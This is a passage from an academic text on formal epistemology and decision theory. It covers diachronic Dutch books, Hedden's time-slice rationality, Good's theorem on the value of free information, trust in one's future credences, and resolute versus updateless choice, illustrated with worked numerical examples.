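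I find this case more damaging than the drug case because Talbott reasons well on both dates, whereas we can blame the drugged Ruth for her loss. It is also ordinary, since people expect to forget most dinners.

### Hedden's theory

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, builds a general theory out of such cases. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. In his view, the rational relations between two time-slices of one person are no different in kind from those between two people. The theory consists of two claims:

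- **Synchronicity.** What you ought to believe now does not depend directly on what you believe at other times. Your past beliefs matter only through their effects on your present state of mind.
- **Impartiality.** Your beliefs about what you think at other times have the same role as your beliefs about what other people think.

One argument for these claims comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and builds two exact copies of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether the original woman is now both people, one of them or neither. If the woman in Los Angeles then receives new evidence, Hedden thinks we can work out what she should believe without settling whether she is the woman from New York. But conditioning ties her credences to those of the woman from New York only if they are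 the same person.

He also argues that being rational means believing sensibly from your own perspective, which consists only of your present mental state. He uses a case from Frank Arntzenius. A fair coin determines whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, the guardians will replace your memories of the voyage with false ones of a mountain journey as you arrive. You go by the mountains, and nobody touches your memory. On the road you are certain of your route. On arrival your credence should drop to 0.5, since you would have the same memories either way and the coin was fair. Under conditioning, you should remain certain, because you have learned nothing new about your route.

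A defender of conditioning might say that the rule covers only gains of evidence, not losses. Hedden replies that we would then need another rule for losses. He would replace conditioning with a principle about which credences a person's *present* evidence supports, however she got it.

Reflection already concerns only present beliefs, since it tells Ruth to defer to what she *now* expects to think later. Hedden objects that it singles out her future self. A better version makes an exception if she expects to be irrational or to have lost evidence, which handles both the drug and the spaghetti cases. But Ruth should also defer to what she believed ten years ago about that day's breakfast, and to a forecaster who knows more about the weather than she does. Hedden therefore prefers a general principle that Ruth should defer to anyone she regards as an expert, which may or may not include her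 later self.

The obvious objection is that some people seem irrational because of how their beliefs change. Hedden's example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without any new evidence. By contrast, a dozen physicists at a conference may each hold a different interpretation and all be rational. Hedden says the physicists can rationally disagree because their evidence differs. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does throughout the day, rationality would require them to agree.

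So Hedden can criticise Frank only by assuming that a body of evidence supports just one set of beliefs. Jeffrey's view doesn't include that assumption, since no prior is privileged and two coherent people with the same evidence can disagree. Without that assumption, each of Frank's opinions could be acceptable when he holds it, and a theory about single moments gives no other reason to criticise him. Someone who accepts both Jeffrey's tolerance and Hedden's time-slices can therefore require only that beliefs at each moment satisfy the probability axioms.

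### A dilemma between two selves

Hedden compares Dutch books over time to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. In his example, your credence in E is 0.5 and your credence in H given E is 0.75, but if you learn E, your credence in H will be 0.65. A bookmaker offers you a cent to accept a package of bets now. The package pays you $30 if E and H are both true, costs you $70 if E is true and H is false, and costs you $5 if E is false. If you learn E, he offers you another cent to accept a bet that costs you $35 if H is true and pays you $65 if it is false. If you accept everything he offers, you lose $5 whatever happens, less the cent or two he paid you.

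By your credences at each time, the two selves expect these results:

| | Earlier self expects | Later self expects, having learned E |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | −$4.985 | −$4.98 |
| Only the earlier self accepts | +$0.01 | −$4.99 |
| Only the later self accepts | −$4.995 | +$0.01 |
| Neither accepts | $0 | $0 |

Each self expects to be a cent better off by accepting its own deal, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither accepted. Hedden concludes that nobody need be irrational. The selves want the same money but disagree about which bets will pay, much as Ruth and her husband do. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* uses Hedden's view to reject a similar demand, that a person's later choices should follow her earlier plan.

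### Seeing the bookmaker coming

Patrick Maher objected in 1992 that an agent who foresees the whole series of bets will refuse the first one. In the lunch example, Ruth gives a probability of 0.5 to the barometer falling and 0.6 to rain given that it falls, but plans to adopt a credence of 0.4 in rain if she sees it fall. She knows that buying the bookmaker's bets today guarantees a loss of ten cents. If refusing costs her nothing, she should refuse, and her odd plan does her no harm.

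Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, answers that the original theorem requires Ruth to trade at her stated prices and doesn't require the bookmaker to reveal his strategy. But he also shows that the Dutch book still works on Maher's terms. Maher assumed that the bookmaker makes no further offers if Ruth refuses today. If he instead returns when the barometer falls and offers her 40 cents for a $1 bet on rain, she will accept, although by her present credences the bet would then be worth 60 cents. She thinks the barometer has an even chance of falling, so refusing today has an expected cost of 0.5 × 20 = 10 cents, the same as the sure loss.

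If the bookmaker adds a small premium to every trade, accepting today looks strictly better to her, even though she foresees the loss, because she collects more premiums. The bookmaker also has reason to return if he shares her present credences and updates by conditioning, because he will then value the bet at 60 cents after a fall and be glad to buy it for 40.

I think Skyrms wins this exchange, but his calculation also helps Christensen. By Ruth's present credences, the whole expected loss comes from the later sale, and today's bets only make that loss certain. The same is true in the drug case. Refusing to sell the ticket on flying won't protect her, because in an hour she will pay 99 cents for one anyway. She would do better to leave her purse with her husband so that she can't buy it. In the barometer case she can also change her plan, but after taking the drug she has no plan that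 she could change.

Skyrms agrees with Maher that rationality does not require agents to do whatever it takes to be coherent. He mentions Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to change his mind about whether he can sail on safely. Ulysses could make that change fit the rule of conditioning by becoming certain now that he will be safe if he hears the song. Skyrms sees no reason for Ulysses to do this, and points out that becoming certain would itself be a change of belief that needs a defence.

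### Learning and self-doubt

Skyrms and Huttegger keep reflection by restricting it to belief changes that the agent regards as learning. Ruth doesn't think the drug will teach her anything about flying, so she needn't defer to what she will believe under its influence. The difficulty is defining learning without appealing to reflection.

Classical Bayesians can do this. Suppose Ruth is certain that she will condition on whichever member of a partition is true. Her later credence in X will be r exactly when her present probability of X, conditional on the true member, is r. Her present probability of X given that her later credence will be r is therefore an average of numbers that all equal r, so it is also r. Reflection thus follows from defining learning as conditioning on a truth.

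Jeffrey's followers can't use that definition, because they think people can learn without conditioning. Huttegger (2017) describes rational learning as fitting new information consistently into one's old beliefs, and extends the idea to learners with much more limited information than classical Bayesians assume. If "consistently" means "in accordance with reflection", the restricted principle reduces to the claim that Ruth should defer to the later opinions she should defer to.

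The restriction still has some effect if we treat "this will be learning" as a judgment that Ruth makes for herself. If she makes that judgment about an hour's thought, reflection determines how she should price every bet that depends on what she will believe afterwards. But if she sincerely judges that brooding is a way to learn about the weather, reflection gives no grounds for correcting her.

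R. A. Briggs distinguished in 2009 between incoherence and self-doubt. The person who gives rain 0.6 on the supposition that the barometer falls, but plans to adopt 0.4 if it does, endorses two conflicting answers to one question. The woman who has taken the drug predicts a credence she doesn't endorse. Her husband could share all her present opinions, including those about her later state of mind, without any fault in his beliefs. According to Hedden, Briggs defends only the Dutch book for conditioning, and Anna Mahtani has disputed the difference Briggs sees between the two Dutch books.

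Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, offers a different test, modelled on logical inconsistency. An agent is incoherent if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under *any* interpretation of the claims involved. Ruth's tickets on rain and no rain show that she is incoherent by this test, because the pair pays exactly a dollar whatever "rain" means. The book for reflection fails the test, because it works only if "her later credence is 0.6" is about the price at which she will later trade. Mahtani leaves open whether there is a book for conditioning that passes.

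In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Rescorla separates the two arguments by their assumptions. He argues that the case for reflection depends on dubious assumptions that the agent is infallible. Without them, someone who obeys the probability axioms and updates by conditioning can violate reflection without facing a sure loss, whereas someone who follows any other updating rule still faces one. The counterexamples to reflection would then not count against conditioning. This doesn't answer Christensen's question about why a sure loss over time is a fault.

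In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski defends demands across time without relying on bets. He argues that Hedden's case does not count against the view that such demands govern *processes*. This view applies naturally to Ruth's hour of thought, in which she might reach the same credence by remembering or by brooding. If her evidence supports 0.6, that is the right credence for her even if she reached it by brooding. Hedden can say that she holds it for a bad reason, since he distinguishes what a person ought to believe from whether she believes it on the right basis. The dispute is then about whether the fault lies in how she thought during the hour or in the basis of her belief at the end of it.

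### Before the drug or the forgetting

Both sides can say that Ruth shouldn't believe she can fly and that Talbott shouldn't doubt what he had for dinner. Those who accept demands across time must say that reflection doesn't apply in these cases, because neither change in belief is learning. They must then admit that a foreseeable sure loss isn't always a sign of irrational beliefs, and explain what else is needed for it to be one.

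Hedden's view handles forgetting more easily, since Talbott's credence fits his evidence on both dates. Its defenders can also say that the drugged Ruth is wrong because she has no evidence that she can fly, and that she would be just as wrong if she had believed it all her life.

A pill with a subtler effect is a harder case for all sides. Ruth's neighbour shares her noon credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in a falling barometer, but his credence in rain given a fall is 0.25, while hers is 0.75. If a pill will give her his opinions, a bookmaker who knows this can sell her the conditional bet for 75 cents before she takes the pill and buy it back for 25 cents afterwards if the barometer falls. If he also sells her a 20-cent ticket that pays 50 cents on a fall, he is sure to make 20 cents. Yet both sets of opinions are coherent, and neither includes a belief as wild as being able to fly.

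If Ruth and her neighbour have the same evidence, Hedden must say that at most one of them has the right credences, so the pill can't replace one reasonable opinion with another. Jeffrey's followers can accept that it does, and can also say that at noon Ruth has good reason to avoid the pill. If the barometer falls, the pill will lead her to choose the garden, which by her noon credences has an expected utility of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the hall. But once the pill has worked, her new credences will be coherent and will favour the garden, and Jeffrey's followers will have no neutral standard by which to call her choice a mistake.

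## Whether a maximiser should want to learn before it acts

At noon Ruth can pay for the garden tables at once, or she can wait an hour and then choose between the garden and the hall. By her noon credences the garden has an expected utility of 0.6. Suppose that waiting costs nothing and will let her read the barometer, which she thinks has a 0.4 chance of falling. If it falls, her credence in rain will rise to 0.75 and she will take the hall, which is worth 0.5. If it doesn't, her credence in rain will drop to one in six, and the garden will be worth 5/6. At noon, waiting is therefore worth

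0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.7,

which is 0.1 more than paying for the garden now. The whole gain comes from the case where the barometer falls and she changes her mind. If she would choose the garden whatever the barometer did, reading it would gain her nothing, but it wouldn't cost her anything either.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never has negative expected value for someone who will condition on it and then choose the best act. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, finds an earlier form of the theorem in L. J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and the basic idea in two manuscript pages that Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

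Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the possible results of a free observation, and let a be any act that Ruth could perform now. On learning eₖ she will choose the act with the highest expected utility given eₖ, which is at least as good, given eₖ, as a. This is true for every result, so it is also true on average:

Σ P(eₖ) · (value of the best act given eₖ) ≥ Σ P(eₖ) · (value of a given eₖ).

The right-hand side is the present expected utility of a. Since a can be any act, including the one that now looks best, waiting is at least as good as acting now. Waiting is strictly better if some result with positive probability would make another act better than her present favourite.

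Brown's argument for conditioning has the same form as Good's. Brown compared conditioning with other ways of revising beliefs, while Good compared it with doing the same thing whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Skyrms spells out several assumptions that the proof needs. Looking must not change the facts that matter to the decision, as it does in a film where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. Ruth must also be certain that she will condition on the result and then choose the best act. A compulsive loser who conditions perfectly and then picks the worst act has no reason to want information.

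### Learning without a proposition

On Jeffrey's view, people often learn without becoming certain of anything they could state, so Good's proof leaves out much of what they would call learning. Another proof covers these cases too.

Let B(p) be the expected utility of the best act available to an agent whose credence in Q is p. Suppose a bet pays +1 if Q is true and −1 if it is false, and the agent may decline it. Accepting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and declining is worth 0. So B(p) is 0 for credences up to 0.5, and above that it is 2p − 1. An agent with a credence of 0.5 gets 0 by choosing now. If it waits, say that its credence will move to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. At 0.8 it will accept a bet worth 0.6, and at 0.2 it will decline, so waiting is worth

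0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3.

The graph of B explains why waiting helps. The expected utility of any single act changes with p along a straight line. B follows whichever line is highest, so its graph can bend upwards but never downwards. Mathematicians call such a function convex. If you join two points on the graph with a straight line, the line never runs below the graph. The average of B at two credences is therefore at least as high as B at the average credence. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of possible credences:

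E[B(later credence)] ≥ B(E[later credence]).

To avoid a Dutch book over time, Ruth must meet the martingale condition, which requires her expected later credence to equal her present credence. The right-hand side is then B(p), the value of acting now.

The proof needs one more step. B(later credence) is the value the agent will later put on its choice, but we want the value it puts on waiting now. The two values are equal if the agent satisfies reflection, and not just the martingale condition.

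None of this depends on how the agent's credences change. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result to agents who use Jeffrey's rule. Skyrms explains that the method treats a proposition about the agent's later credences in the cells of the partition as if it were the evidence. Given reflection and rigidity, the agent's present credences have the same structure as if it were going to learn that proposition and condition on it, so Good's proof still works.

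For example, suppose Ruth can stock her cloth for a day, which is worth +1 if it sells and −1 if it doesn't. Her credence in a sale is 0.56, so stocking it now is worth 0.12. She expects that a look by candlelight has a 0.3 chance of lowering that credence to 0.42, as it did before, and a 0.7 chance of raising it to 0.62. If her credence falls, she won't stock the cloth, and if it rises, stocking the cloth will be worth 0.24. Looking first is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.168, which is more than stocking it now, even though no look will make her certain of the colour.

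Ramsey may have been close to this version too. In his note, he proves that the curve for B is convex, then considers an agent who will learn whether a proposition k is true, where k matters only because it changes the probability of another proposition, a. Skyrms reads this as a case of Jeffrey's rule with two possible results. He adds that Ramsey had copied out a passage from an 1851 paper by W. F. Donkin that partly anticipates the rule.

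Skyrms then drops the partition as well. The agent may expect an observation of a kind it can't foresee, or it may expect to observe nothing and only think, perhaps reaching an insight. As long as it satisfies reflection, it should still expect to choose at least as well afterwards as it would now.

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to wait, but she has no barometer and would only spend the hour thinking. She expects to end with a credence in rain of either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chances. At 0.2 she will choose the garden, and at 0.6 the hall.

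| | Value at noon if she ends at 0.2 | Value at noon if she ends at 0.6 | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will put together what she knows, and satisfies reflection | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| She will brood, and at noon expects her mood to have no bearing on the weather | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Paying for the garden at noon is worth 0.6. She should wait if she expects to think, but pay at noon if she expects to brood, even though she assigns the same probabilities to the same later credences in both rows.

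### Paying not to learn

Brooding is merely useless as evidence, but a change of belief can also be perverse. In an example that Skyrms takes from *Star Trek*, Khan holds you prisoner and is about to put a worm in your brain that will make you condition on the *opposite* of whatever an experiment shows.

The experiment has two equally likely results, positive and negative. Your credence in Q is 2/3 given a positive result and 1/3 given a negative one, so it is now 1/2. After the experiment, you can take the same bet as before, which pays +1 if Q is true and −1 if it is false.

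| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Your present credence in Q, given this result | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Your later credence in Q, thanks to the worm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| What you will do | Decline | Accept |
| Value of doing so by your later credence | 0 | +1/3 |
| Value of doing so by your present credence | 0 | −1/3 |

You foresee an even chance of accepting a bet that, on your current beliefs, loses 1/3 on average. The experiment is worth −1/6 to you, so you should be willing to pay up to 1/6 to avoid it. You could equally pay a friend up to 1/6 to make sure you decline the bet.

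Your expected later credence is still 1/2, so you meet the martingale condition. If you relied on that condition alone, you would average your later valuations, 0 and +1/3, and conclude that the experiment was worth +1/6, when it is actually worth −1/6.

The experiment produces useful information, but the worm makes you misuse it. It would be even better for your friend to place the bet whenever you want to decline it and refuse it whenever you want to accept. That arrangement is worth +1/6, so you should pay up to 1/3 for it if the alternative is to leave your later self free to choose.

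Ulysses is in a similar position, since he distrusts what the Sirens' song will make him believe. Skyrms describes him as trying to keep the song from reaching him and making sure he can't act on it if it does.

A maximiser designed to learn therefore needs to trust the way its beliefs will change. If it doesn't, maximising expected utility can itself give it a reason to avoid evidence or to restrain its later self. Making it better at choosing acts won't remove that reason, because it already chooses correctly by its present credences. Its trust or distrust affects its choices even when mistaken. An agent that would learn well but expects a worm will pay to stay ignorant, and an agent that wrongly trusts its brooding will wait.

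### How much trust is enough

An agent that satisfies Reflection trusts its later opinions enough to make waiting worthwhile, but less trust will often do. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that you defer to someone if, whatever choice you face, you would be at least as willing to base it on their opinions as on your own. They call this condition Value, and it can apply to a forecaster or to your own later self.

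Value can hold where reflection fails because a person may be unsure what her own credences are. Suppose Ruth's credence in rain is 0.5, and she expects that an hour's thought will move it to 0.9 if it is going to rain and to 0.2 if it isn't. If she then knew her exact credence and remembered these two possibilities, she could work out for certain whether it will rain, so we have to assume that she won't be able to tell exactly how confident she is.

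Reflection fails in this case. Given that her later credence will be 0.9, her present credence in rain is 1, because she will reach 0.9 only if it is going to rain. The martingale condition fails too, because her expected later credence is 0.55. She should clearly still wait, because she is sure to end up closer to the truth. Choosing a venue now is worth 0.5, while waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, because she will hire the hall if it is going to rain and use the garden if it isn't.

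For the opposite case, suppose her credence in rain will fall to 0.2 if it is going to rain and rise to 0.8 if it isn't. Her expected later credence equals her current credence of 0.5, but she will pick the wrong venue either way. So a match between her current credence and her expected later credence is neither necessary nor sufficient for her to want to wait.

Dorst and colleagues look for a condition on credences that is equivalent to Value, and call it total trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t, your estimate of X, on the supposition that the other person's estimate is at least t, must itself be at least t:

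E(X | their estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t.

An estimate here is an expected value. If you learn that the other person's estimate of X is at least some number, yours must be at least that number too, though the two estimates don't have to match. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least", because the condition applies to −X as well as X.

A choice between two acts shows why total trust leads to Value. Let D be how much better the outcome of act 1 would be than that of act 2. Your later self will choose act 1 if her estimate of D is at least 0. By total trust, your own estimate of D, given that hers is at least 0, is also at least 0, so you approve of her choosing act 1 in those cases and, by the same reasoning, act 2 in the others. You therefore expect her to do at least as well as you would by picking either act now. The proof for more than two acts takes more work.

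The converse is simpler. Suppose total trust fails, so that you expect X to be worth less than t when her estimate of it is at least t. Suppose also that she can choose between X and a fixed sum just below t. She will take X exactly when you would rather have the money, so you would prefer to take the money now rather than let her choose.

You can trust an expert about every *proposition* and still have reason not to let them decide for you. Dorst and colleagues found an example by computer. You give three possibilities probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet pays 29, −3 or −13 accordingly, so you value it at −0.26. The expert meets the test for every proposition, even conditionally on any other, but will accept the bet whichever possibility is true, so you should want to make the decision yourself.

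Even an agent that expects a change in its credences to make it more accurate may want to avoid the change. Suppose Ruth's credence in rain is 0.4, and there is an even chance that it will rise to 0.9. Otherwise it will stay at 0.4. She now thinks that rain has a probability of 0.8 if her credence rises and 0 if it doesn't. Her expected Brier penalty for rain therefore falls from 0.24 to 0.165. But suppose she will then be offered, for 85 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. She will buy it if her credence has risen to 0.9, although by her present credences it will then be worth only 80 cents. Since there is an even chance that she will make this purchase, with an expected loss of 5 cents, she would pay up to 2.5 cents now to avoid the change. The Brier score is only one of a wide class of accuracy measures, which covers estimates of quantities as well as credences in propositions. Dorst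 and colleagues prove that total trust amounts to expecting greater accuracy on *every* measure in this class.

#### Agents that know their own minds

Dorst and colleagues report from earlier work that Value is equivalent to reflection if a maximiser knows exactly what its credences are and might face any decision at all. The second condition matters because many agents face only a narrow range of decisions.

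Suppose Ruth's credence in rain is 0.5, and she foresees three possible results of an hour's thought:

| Later credence in rain | Chance of this result | Present credence in rain, given this result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

Half the time she will be slightly too confident of rain, so reflection fails. She should still want to wait before any choice whose outcome depends only on whether it rains. For example, she can buy a $1 rain ticket for 58 cents, which she would decline now. After the hour she will buy it if her credence is 1 or 0.6. By her present credences, that gains her 42 cents in the first case and loses her 8 cents in the second, so waiting is worth

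1/4 × 42 − 1/2 × 8 = 6.5 cents.

She would expect 10.5 cents if she could avoid being overconfident. Her overconfidence costs her 4 cents of that, but thinking is still better than not thinking.

The result changes if the stakes can depend on her later credence as well as on the weather. Suppose the same 58-cent bet is cancelled and refunded unless her credence ends at 0.6. She then loses 8 cents on average whenever the bet stands and gains nothing otherwise, so she should want to avoid the hour's thought. The Dutch books for reflection and for the martingale condition both use stakes of this kind. If nobody can offer her such bets, she can have good reason to learn even if she violates reflection.

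Dorst and colleagues draw a related distinction in defence of people who are unsure of their own credences. They prove that if Value holds, nobody can make a Dutch book against the change of belief using a fixed list of options at each time. A bookmaker can still make one if he adjusts his price to the person's later credence, but then the list isn't fixed, because buying a ticket for 90 cents and buying it for 20 are different options. They are inclined to doubt that such a loss proves anyone irrational, but regard the matter as unsettled.

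### When looking isn't free

Even complete trust doesn't justify thinking for ever. If reading the barometer costs Ruth more than 0.1, she should pay for the garden at noon. Thinking also takes time and effort, but Skyrms points out a problem that remains even if learning is free. Suppose Ruth can always put off her decision and get another piece of free information. At each step Good's theorem seems to favour one more look, but if she always looks again she will never hold the lunch. The theorem compares acting now with learning and *then acting*, so it doesn't support a policy of never acting, and Ruth has to evaluate her policy as a whole.

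An agent that thinks before it acts can also fail to act because its thinking goes round in circles. Skyrms discusses a demon who is good at predicting which of two boxes you will take and puts money in the other one, putting $1,000 in box A or $1,100 in box B. As you come close to choosing either box, you realise that the money is probably in the other. The demon will boil you in oil if you toss a coin. If further thought might leave you with no box, it may be better to pick one straight away. Skyrms suggests that a time limit with a default choice can help in such cases, but if the default is a random choice, it won't help against a demon who punishes you for randomising.

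Other people may also react to what you learn, or to the fact that you have learned it. Say that Ruth puts the chance of rain at 0.6, and her neighbour offers her a bet that pays +1 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't. The bet's expected value to her is 0.2. If he sees her go to the barometer, he will withdraw the offer, so she will lose that 0.2 by looking, even if looking takes no effort. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the same acts remain available afterwards. If she could look without his noticing, the theorem would apply.

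Newcomb's problem is a harder case because the predictor has already acted. You may take an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose she is right nine times out of ten, whichever you choose. In the decision theory of Jeffrey's 1965 book, you weight the outcomes of an act by their probabilities *given that you perform it*. Taking only the opaque box is good evidence that it is full, so that choice has an expected value of $900,000.

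Now she offers you a free look inside the opaque box, and tells you that her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. Whatever you see, you will take both boxes, since that is sure to get you $1,000 more. But people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty, so by Jeffrey's theory looking is worth only 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. By the same theory, you should pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking, even though you fully trust your eyes and your updating. So Good's theorem fails in Jeffrey's decision theory, even though his account of learning inspired the theorem's most general form.

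Skyrms takes this as a point in favour of causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about and doesn't count it as evidence of what is already in the box. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes whether or not she looks first, so she has no reason to pay to avoid looking. Skyrms argues that the theorem holds generally for causal theories, provided the information is really free and tells you only which state the world is in.

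Wolfgang Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which Good's formula values a look inside the box at nearly $1,001,000. He thinks this is clearly wrong, and he doubts that Skyrms's repair works. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false. They replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question, so looking is rational only when it is a way of doing that. By this standard, a look inside the opaque box is no use to someone who will take both boxes whatever she sees. A look at the barometer can help Ruth, because she will hire the hall if the barometer has fallen and use the garden if it hasn't.

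## Whether to optimise one plan in advance or choose again after each change of belief

An agent can maximise expected utility once or many times. An advance planner starts by choosing a complete plan that covers every case it can foresee. It picks the plan with the highest expected utility by its starting credences, then follows it. An agent that chooses again maximises expected utility each time it has to act, using the credences it has then, and doesn't hold itself to a plan.

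For Ruth's lunch, both designs lead to the same choices. At noon, before she reads the barometer, she can compare four plans:

| If the barometer falls | If it does not | Expected utility at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | Garden | 0.6 |
| Hall | Hall | 0.5 |
| Hall | Garden | 0.7 |
| Garden | Hall | 0.4 |

The best plan is to hire the hall if the barometer falls and otherwise use the garden. If she makes no plan and conditions on whether it falls, she picks the same venues.

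An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best beforehand agrees with the choices it makes when the time comes. A conditioner is dynamically consistent because a plan's expected utility, as in Brown's theorem, is a sum with one term for each possible result. The act planned for each result affects only that result's term, so Ruth can find the best plan by maximising each term separately. A conditioner who has learned the result maximises the term for that result.

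The argument assumes that Ruth can list the possible results at noon and will condition on the one that occurs. It also assumes that, if the barometer falls, what she gets depends only on what she does then, and not on what she would have done if it had stayed up. If any of these assumptions fails, the two designs can lead to different actions.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Suppose first that Ruth won't update by conditioning. The barometer is broken, and she knows that an hour of brooding will raise her credence in rain from 0.4 to 0.6 whether or not it is going to rain. At noon she can pay a deposit that commits her to the garden and lowers her utility by 0.02, or she can leave the choice open until one o'clock.

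| | Value by her noon credences | Value by her one o'clock credences |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the deposit | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Leave it open, then take the garden | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Leave it open, then take the hall | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A *naive* chooser picks the plan that now looks best without asking whether she will keep to it. If Ruth is naive, she leaves the choice open, intending to take the garden, and at one o'clock she takes the hall. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her later choices and works backwards from them. If Ruth is sophisticated, she sees that leaving the choice open will lead her to take the hall, worth 0.5, so she pays the deposit. A *resolute* chooser leaves the choice open and then takes the garden because she planned to, although by then she thinks the hall is better.

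Resolution does best by Ruth's noon credences, but it requires her to act at one o'clock against the opinion she holds then. Whether she should do so depends on whether having made the plan gives her any reason to follow it.

How much money-pump arguments can prove depends on the same question. Gustafsson (2022) uses them in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend expected utility theory. Each describes an otherwise rational agent that violates a supposed requirement of rationality and therefore pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance exactly what offers it would face.

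In one of his examples, you can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in your coffee and two, or between two and three. When you can't taste a difference, you prefer less sugar. But you can tell one lump from three, and you prefer three. So you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. A waiter brings you one lump and offers to swap it for three, then the three for two, then the two for one if you pay a penny. If you take each offer as it comes, you end up with one lump again and a penny less. A naive chooser can lose the penny too, by accepting the first two swaps to get two lumps and then wanting the third swap.

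A sophisticated chooser avoids this loss. She foresees that if she accepted the second swap, she would also accept the third and end up with one lump and a penny less. She prefers three lumps to that, so she stops after the first swap.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a money pump that works against an agent who foresees her own later choices. In the example, you have a cup with one lump of sugar, and you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. A waiter first offers to go away for a penny and leave you with your one lump. If you refuse, he offers two lumps, and if you refuse those, he offers three. Accepting any offer ends the dealings. You would accept three lumps at the last offer, so at the middle offer you would accept two, which you prefer to three. Your first choice is therefore between two lumps and one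 lump less a penny. You prefer one lump to two by more than a penny, so you pay, although you could have kept your one lump for nothing by refusing every offer.

A resolute chooser refuses every offer and keeps both the cup and the penny. Gustafsson's argument therefore needs a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. He defends it by asking what could justify refusing the three lumps at the last offer, when you prefer them, all things considered. A defender of resolution can say that sticking to the plan leaves you better off than if you had never made it, but Gustafsson replies that never having made it is no longer one of your options. You could also avoid the loss by changing your preferences so that the three lumps don't tempt you, but then you would have given up the preferences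 he called irrational.

His reply is persuasive in the coffee example, where nothing about the drinker changes between the offers. Gustafsson keeps the agent's preferences fixed, so his money pumps don't show that anything is wrong with Ruth's preferences at noon or at one o'clock. Her deposit is more like the losses of the couple who disagree about the weather.

Money pumps are part of the usual case for maximising expected utility, but they don't work against an agent that plans in advance. It decides once and keeps to its plan, so nobody can exploit it with a series of offers, even if its preferences run in a circle. Its builder therefore needs some other reason to make it a maximiser. Circular preferences would still make that one decision difficult, because whichever cup it chose from those with one, two and three lumps of sugar, it would prefer another.

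### A policy worth $4,950

The two designs can also lead to different choices when the agent conditions perfectly. In a case adapted from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), with heads and tails swapped, an honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. On tails, she gives you $10,000 if she predicts that you would have paid on heads. You learn all this only after the coin has landed heads.

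| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that plans in advance pays on heads, while an agent that chooses again conditions on heads, sees that paying costs $100 and brings in nothing, and refuses. Neither is wrong about the probabilities. They disagree because the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads. The act for heads therefore affects both terms of the expected payoff, so the planner can't choose it by looking at the heads term alone.

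According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents that follow causal decision theory or evidential decision theory (the kind Jeffrey proposed) refuse to pay, while agents that follow updateless decision theory pay. An updateless agent still notices that the coin landed heads, but it does what was best for that case according to its starting credences, instead of recalculating the value of each policy with tails ruled out.

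An agent that chooses again loses out only when it had no chance to bind itself beforehand. If it hears of the game before the toss, the difference between the two approaches largely disappears. Nesov mentions a contract under which the agent loses $1,000 to a third party if it refuses to pay the predictor. The agent would sign this contract before the toss, and after heads it would pay the predictor $100 to avoid losing $1,000.

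The predictor needn't be very accurate. If she judges your policy correctly with probability q, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 0.505. The other beings you might meet matter more. One of Nesov's readers imagined a rival who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* the first predictor. If you expect to meet one or the other, and the chance of meeting the rival is above about a third, the best plan is to refuse. Whether an advance planner pays after heads therefore depends on how likely it once thought it was to meet the rival, even though it has met the predictor instead.

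A symmetrical version makes the case for planning stronger. The predictor asks you for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. A planner gains $9,900 for certain. An agent that treats what it would have done in the other case as already settled keeps its $100 and never gets the prize. The planner does better in every outcome, not just on average. But some agents that choose again can also win, because they take their own payment as evidence that they would have paid in the other case, and so they pay.

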